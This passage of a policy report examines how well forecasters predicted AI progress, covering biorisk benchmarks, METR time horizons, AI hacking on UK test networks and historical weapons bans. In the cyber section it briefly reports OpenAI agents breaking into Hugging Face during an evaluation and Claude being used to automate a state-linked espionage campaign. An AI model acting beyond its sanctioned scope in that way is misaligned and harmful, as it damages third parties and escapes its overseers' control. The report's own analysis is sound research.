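Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The questions favored both rules, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A trend line might still have missed the jump in AI scores. But the result agrees with the older audits, in which forecasters who extended numerical trends did better than those who relied on opinion.

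The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, so these scores don't help a government decide whose warnings about AI to trust.

### The virology test

In a separate survey, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when language models would reach certain capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

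The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. That was more than five years early, so it clearly counts as an early arrival under the first section's test.

The experts had also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the top team. It fell to about 0.4% if developers put safeguards on their models and governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

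### The laboratory trial

A model can answer an expert's question well without being much use to a beginner. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help beginners. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either leading language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five laboratory tasks, three of which the researchers treated as core.

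Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The models ran without their usual safety filters and included o3, which had already matched the top virologists on the test.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts.

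| Group | Would succeed with the internet alone | Would succeed with models too |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues were also too optimistic. When deciding how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them.

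The trial is weak evidence about how much the models helped because so few people succeeded. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The forecasters had expected models to make success about 2.25 times as likely (27% with models, 12% without), which is within that range. They clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but it is less clear whether they overestimated how much models would help. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but the improvement they expected, from 30% to 40%, is close to the pooled estimate.

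The models also seem to have helped people make partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher among people with models for 21 of them.

One reason the model did so well on the test but helped so little in the laboratory may be that experts write the test questions in technical language, as Hong and colleagues point out. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Some of the laboratory skills are also physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it.

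Practice with models may matter too. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and two fifths of those with access never uploaded an image to one. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check.

The test and the trial measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. A rule triggered by the test score would have taken effect in April 2025, but this trial's evidence would not have triggered a rule that required a proven increase in novices' success.

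The forecasters' views on risk changed little afterwards. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The earlier panel had said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, but o3 had already done so when these forecasters gave their starting estimate of 0.3%. Experts may not revise their estimates as much as they say they will, though the two panels had different members and answered slightly different questions.

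The median forecaster now expects that if researchers repeat the trial, 7% of novices will succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts could be too low. The FAA made a similar downward correction after overestimating drone sales in 2016, and its next forecasts for commercial drones were far too low.

### A panel's forecasts about mathematics

The institute also runs the panel whose robotaxi forecasts appeared earlier in this report. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Most of the panel expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

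In 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The forecast covered the three easier tiers, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems has very probably passed 75% on the others.

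The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040, though a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

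On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. Alpöge says he steered the search and Claude supplied a key idea near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Two organisations that develop the proof-checking software and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

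The proof came quickly, even by the standards of 2026. A hundred days earlier, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem.

Yet the panel's forecasts can't be scored. Reynolds explains that, under the question's rules, a problem is solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes it as solved. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably necessary. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that a computer check isn't enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

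If a journal publishes the proof in 2027, the Clay Institute could recognise it in 2029 at the earliest. The institute took seven years after publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved. The answer for 2030 could therefore still be no, even though AI helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who predicted a slow spread of robotaxis, noticed the Clay Institute's two-year rule. He gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, when the panel's median was 20%. He will almost certainly score well for 2027, even though AI will have helped to solve a prize problem before that year begins. Some panel members may also have lowered their forecasts to allow for the institute's rules, so the 20% is an unreliable guide to how likely they thought a proof was.

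Mayland gave most weight to a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. A rival company solved one a few months later than he had estimated. Ignoring Hassabis would have been a mistake in this case, although company leaders have reasons to exaggerate, as the promises about driverless cars showed.

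### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then fits a curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, h is the model's "50% time horizon", and b reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter. If b is 1, for example, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

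A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people new to the project about two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people, so a model usually needs less time for the same work. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score the results. Somebody who already knows the project would also work faster than the newcomers used for comparison.

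Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median prediction of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. More than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had occurred within three weeks of the survey opening.

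The experts also predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2028. Models may already have reached eight hours. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% success. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it was nearly 11 hours by 20 November.

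Individual forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews predictions that Cotra, who now works at METR, made on 14 January. The best model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought progress might have sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between about 15 and 40 hours.

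In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Still, of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Cotra subtitled her review *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* and raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

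If the working week in the November results means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Cotra's first median was too low, though the result is at the upper edge of her range. Her revised guess looks too high, because even if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours on 20 November to only about 52 hours by the end of December. METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks since she wrote, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

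Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, expected too much of AI in 2025. He wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen fairly good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. He calculated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run.

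Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It hasn't slowed yet. The horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. Someone who extended this rate from the model with a five-hour horizon in late 2025 would have predicted about 50 hours for late 2026, closer than either of Cotra's guesses. But in January it was hard to know whether to extend the recent trend or the slower long-run one, and the two led to very different predictions.

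The measure also makes some kinds of progress look larger than others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a line through both periods assumes that equal multiples are equally hard.

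### Tests and real work

Measurement is getting harder as models improve. In May METR warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Models do worse on those of its newer tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

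Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap when it gave six leading models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses figures OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does their own research tasks. By his numbers, the 80% horizon (how long a task takes a person when AI has an 80% chance of completing it) was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

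Part of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which would shorten the measured horizon of even a very good model. He also inferred the benchmark horizons from a broader index of AI capabilities instead of using METR's direct measurements. But the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks.

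Other evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads this as several months ahead of AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, whereas Naam finds real work far behind it. Outsiders can't easily check METR's finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

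Both could be right, because a model that fails most long tasks can still speed up research if people give it the parts it does well and check the results. Naam's comparison of growth rates at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, which is too short to tell whether performance at work trails the test scores by a year or two or is growing much more slowly.

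## How did cyber tools spread beyond the few who could build them?

A cyber tool is software for breaking into, spying on or damaging computers. A skilled team may need years to build a good one, but copying it costs almost nothing. In 2017 attackers reused a tool that had leaked from an American intelligence agency and caused billions of dollars of damage within weeks. Since September 2026, more attackers have been combining ready-made hacking software with AI models that do much of the hacking. No one published a dated forecast of the leak, but British officials have published several about AI.

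### The leak of 2017

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool to exploit it, later known as EternalBlue. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and that staff had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The staff had evidently thought about a leak, but there is no public sign that anyone estimated when one might happen.

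| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on export controls for intrusion software |
| May 2015 | The US government proposes its version, which it later withdraws |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers begins publishing NSA tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a fix for the Windows flaw |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
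| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins |
| December 2017 | Wassenaar members narrow the controls |
| March 2022 | The American version takes effect |

WannaCry locked people out of their files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and ambulances. NotPetya looked similar but permanently destroyed data. It started in Ukraine and spread to multinationals such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and a White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

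Both of those governments already employed skilled hackers, but the leak saved them the work of finding the flaw themselves. Some ordinary criminals were also using the same tool to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers before WannaCry appeared.

Neither attack counts as an early arrival by the first section's test, because there is no dated expectation to compare it with. The attacks are better evidence of how fast a tool can spread. A worldwide attack came 28 days after the tool was published, too soon for any government to have written a new rule.

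### Why export controls could not stop it

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which also limits drones, already had a rule about hacking tools. Its members added it in December 2013, mainly because European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

The members defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and then takes or changes data or makes the device follow outside instructions. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

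Security researchers objected strongly when the US government published its draft export rule in 2015. Researchers often have to prove that a flaw is real by showing how an attacker would exploit it, which means producing the kind of material the rule covered. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence to explain it to that company, and the flaw would have stayed open while the researcher waited. A security firm with staff in several countries might have needed a licence to discuss an attack internally.

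The US government received more than 200 comments on its draft, most of them critical, and withdrew it. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American version took effect more than eight years after the original agreement.

Adopting the export controls sooner would have done little against the leak. Export controls rely on sellers applying for licences, which the Shadow Brokers would not have done. The Wassenaar Arrangement also exempts software in the public domain, so once EternalBlue was online, passing it on was no longer a controlled export. North Korea isn't a member, and although Russia is, the Arrangement doesn't stop members from using tools themselves.

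The controls' drafters were trying to stop companies from selling spyware, so it would be unfair to call the controls a failure for this reason. But the controls do suggest that the drafters expected dangerous tools to spread through sales by identifiable firms. The rule on when an agency may keep a flaw secret mattered more in 2017. The White House had an internal procedure for this and published a revised version in November 2017, five months after NotPetya.

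### What British officials expected of AI

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published dated assessments of how AI will change cyberattacks. They are easier to score than most official statements because they use a fixed scale of probabilities, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

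In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* said AI's main benefit to attackers was in phishing, or tricking people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The agency thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. It expected that over the next two years AI would not help unskilled attackers move through a network after breaking in, and would give even the most capable states very little help with this. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI and advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

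The second assessment, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. It contains two forecasts that are now worth checking:

- AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and intense, and it was highly likely to do so by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones.
- Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish were unlikely up to 2027, and skilled people would "need to remain in the loop".

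The agency also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed six months later. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate 80–90% of an operation against about 30 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that they got into only a few.

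The campaign fits the NCSC's forecast better than the headlines suggested. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, and some of the passwords that Claude reported finding didn't work. The agency had also said that only highly capable states could make full use of AI in advanced operations in the near term. Still, if 80–90% of the work was already automated when Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, four months after the assessment, little was left to automate. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to check that percentage.

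### The test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must take over without human help. The first range a model completed, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

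Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It usually got a good part of the way in the others, and its average was 22 steps. Later results come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and, for the last three rows, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
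| The Last Ones (small company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

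Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. Its designers deliberately left a way in on earlier ranges but not on this one, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also describes stronger security controls. AISI spent five months building the range with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

OpenAI's models solved the UK's hardest cyber test the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed about 43 hours and $429. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating.

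The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help from the released version. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security staff to watch for intruders or respond to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. As Thesis9 notes, the range is smaller than most company networks, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

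The Last Ones also starts with the attacker having access to the network, and it doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. Neither range therefore measures a whole real attack, in which the intruder has to get in from outside and stay hidden.

Tests on real products show clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* examined whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

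### Did the capability come early?

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the institute as caught off guard. This expectation can't be scored because "a lot longer" gives no date.

The institute's numerical forecasts are better evidence. AISI tracks a cyber version of METR's time horizon, and in November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8 times as long at the November rate and almost six times as long at the February rate. Anyone who planned with the November figure would have been badly behind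 within a few months.

It is less clear whether the NCSC was wrong to call fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network without human help in November 2026, but it started inside the network and faced no defenders. A stronger counterexample came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. But the NCSC was writing about attacks by hackers and spies, and nobody had deployed these agents to attack the company.

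Even if either event counts, "unlikely" on the NCSC's scale allows about a one-in-three chance, so the agency's judgement looks somewhat too cautious rather than foolish. The larger problem is how people use such a judgement. An official who read "unlikely to 2027" as "not before 2027" would have had no plan for it happening sooner.

The 2024 assessment has dated more noticeably. The agency had expected that for two years AI would be of little or no help in moving through a network, which is largely what The Last Ones range tests. A model completed the range about three months after those two years ended, so the forecast was not wrong, but it didn't stay useful for long.

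These skills are also hard to monitor separately. The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that AISI thinks they increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. An inspector looking for a company building a hacking model could have missed their development.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

On 3 November 2026, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that software makers were already fixing far more flaws, partly because AI was finding them, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

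Three weeks later the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The two statements may refer to different things, since attackers can use AI without exploiting newly found flaws. But if the later statement is right, the increase had been under way for at least a month when Horne described it as still to come.

The attackers are using software that security professionals designed to test their clients' defences. They connect it to cheap AI models that anyone can download, or to stronger ones through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that one such program was allegedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and that the FBI says both criminals and state-backed groups use it. This is deployment as the first section defines it, because the attackers did not develop the tools they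 use.

The NCSC's own findings are the best reasons not to exaggerate the danger. The agency found that attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs cost little to run and search faster and more thoroughly than people do, but they are easy to detect. Investigators will therefore notice a clumsy automated attack more often than a careful human one, which may make the rise in automated attacks look larger than it is.

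The attacks did not come early, and they closely match the NCSC's May 2025 forecast of more attacks before 2027, by familiar methods and from a wider range of people. The agency predicted the attacks better than it predicted what the best models could do, probably because most attackers don't need the best models.

The attacks are preventable, but that is limited reassurance because WannaCry was preventable too. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Britain's National Audit Office concluded that basic security practice would have protected the health service. By 2025, according to the NCSC, attackers were exploiting newly announced flaws within days, and it expected AI to shorten that time further. Installing fixes once a month may have been good practice in 2017, but it would be a serious risk now.

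Few attackers seem to have had a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, so the harm attackers have done with AI so far is weak evidence of what they could do with one. The NCSC's newer forecasts extend to 2028, by which time the UK will likely face AI attacks on critical infrastructure such as power and water, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). Like the older forecasts with a deadline, this one would still be correct if the attacks came next month.

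How soon attackers catch up depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In tests in 2025, AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind the leading models, and the gap has since narrowed. If an open model took 6 to 10 months to match GPT-6.2 Astra, it would appear between about May and September 2027. The wait could be longer, because AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will repeat the leading models' most recent jumps in capability. It could also be much shorter if somebody stole GPT-6.2 Astra, as happened with the NSA's tools, although the thieves would need powerful computers to run it.

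## What happened when rules waited for a technology to mature?

Sometimes negotiators know that a technology is immature and choose the kind of rule to fit. Governments and scientists have banned dropping bombs from balloons for a few years, banned blinding lasers outright, set conditions for creating genome-edited babies, and put off any rule on autonomous weapons.

### Bombs from balloons

In 1899 delegates from 26 countries met in The Hague for a peace conference. Russia proposed a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons, and its delegate said that armies already had enough ways to injure each other. A Dutch general feared that balloons would drop gas on troops who had no defence against it. A subcommittee voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban.

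A week later William Crozier, an American army captain, asked the delegates to limit the ban to five years. He said that balloons could not be steered and carried little, so their explosives would fall on soldiers and civilians alike without affecting the outcome. But an improved balloon might strike the critical point of a battle, end the fighting sooner and spare everyone who was elsewhere. Nobody had experience of such a weapon, and Crozier urged the conference to "confine our action within the limits of our knowledge". He argued that if the weapon still looked undesirable later, there would be time to extend the ban. A Russian attempt to get ten years failed, and the conference unanimously adopted the five-year ban.

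Later writers disagree about what Crozier wanted. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) cites one commentator who says he fought for a permanent ban and another who describes the American delegation as perhaps the ban's most active opponent. The record partly supports both, because Crozier voted for the permanent ban before he moved to shorten it.

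The ban came into force in September 1900 and expired in September 1905. By then the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane. When a second conference met in 1907, France had a steerable airship that had carried its prime minister around Paris, and Germany had one that flew at 30 miles an hour. Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years. Britain proposed extending it instead to the end of a third peace conference, which passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. France, Germany and Russia voted against it. Japan abstained because it saw little point in binding itself while other military powers stayed free. Britain and the United States were the only great powers that ratified the new declaration, and according to the Lieber Institute neither had much of a military air programme.

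The declaration applied only to wars in which every participant had joined it, and Italy had not. In November 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey in Libya, an Italian pilot carried out what Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's First Warplane* describes as the first aerial bombardment. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law, concluded that the declaration bound neither side, even though Turkey had signed it.

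The Hague declaration on bombing did not restrain anyone in the First World War, when German air raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain. In 1923 a member of parliament asked why Britain was not following it. Sir Samuel Hoare replied that it covered only wars between its parties and that very few powers had ratified it (Hansard, 1923). In 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

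The third peace conference never met, so the 1907 ban has never expired. The United States and China are still formally parties, although China may not consider itself bound. Ukraine and Russia are not parties, and Ukraine has recently sent balloons carrying explosives and attack drones into Russia.

Crozier had assumed that states would learn what aircraft could do before deciding whether to keep the ban. But the states building aircraft learned the most, and by 1907 most of them no longer wanted a ban. Collingridge's dilemma normally concerns industries and consumers whose dependence on a technology makes it hard to regulate. In this case, military planners made the weapon hard to regulate before it had been used in a war.

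The balloon ban might have failed even without its time limit. The 1899 conference also banned shells designed to spread poisonous gas, and that ban had no time limit. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, opposed the gas ban because no such shell was in practical use or had been properly tested, so delegates would be voting without knowing its effects. The United States refused to sign, and Britain joined only in 1907. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the declaration did not cover, and both sides later fired gas shells.

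### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. A few states interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Louise Doswald-Beck was a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led the campaign for a ban, so she was well informed but not neutral.

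The technology's immaturity made a ban harder to achieve at this stage. Governments were reluctant to negotiate about a weapon that might never appear, and they wanted to spend their time on landmines, which were injuring people every day. Some officials also argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts to establish what the weapons could do, how blindness affects soldiers compared with other injuries, and whether existing law prohibited such attacks. The experts disagreed about the law, but most wanted a specific rule anyway.

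Supporters of a protocol on blinding lasers had a chance to get one in autumn 1995, when a conference in Vienna would review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. By January of that year, 25 countries supported the protocol. Only the United States openly opposed it, but the conference was likely to require consensus, so one opponent could block it.

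Then, in spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, and its leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck believes these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer regard the weapons as a distant prospect.

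In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy. States adopted the protocol on 13 October, about a week after the Pentagon ordered the army to stop its rifle-mounted laser programme.

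The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It doesn't cover accidental blinding by other military lasers. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and Britain and the United States would not accept a text that exposed their soldiers to war crimes charges for using them. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected, partly because such a ban would need inspections, and the conference left it out.

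This narrow wording made agreement much easier, since armies could keep every laser they relied on. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to agree, because their own soldiers would become targets once other countries caught up. The ICRC told the conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts had estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most.

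The ban seems to have held. In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* stated that nobody, including states outside the protocol, had ever produced such weapons or used them in armed conflict. That may be too strong, since British warships carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s, and a 1997 CIA document attributed more than 4,000 eye injuries among Iranian soldiers to Iraqi lasers during the 1980–88 war. The protocol also has no system for checking compliance and doesn't prohibit stockpiling. The main evidence that states have complied is that nobody has reported a serious breach.

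It is hard to know how much of this success to credit to the ban. Aircraft changed how armies fought, whereas a soldier with a blinding laser can do little that a soldier with a rifle can't. Generals may have given up the lasers because they didn't need them. Timing also helped, because the weapons were close enough to production to worry governments, but no large army depended on them yet. That period lasted only a few months in 1995, and the ICRC was able to use it because it had started collecting evidence six years earlier.

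### Genome-edited babies

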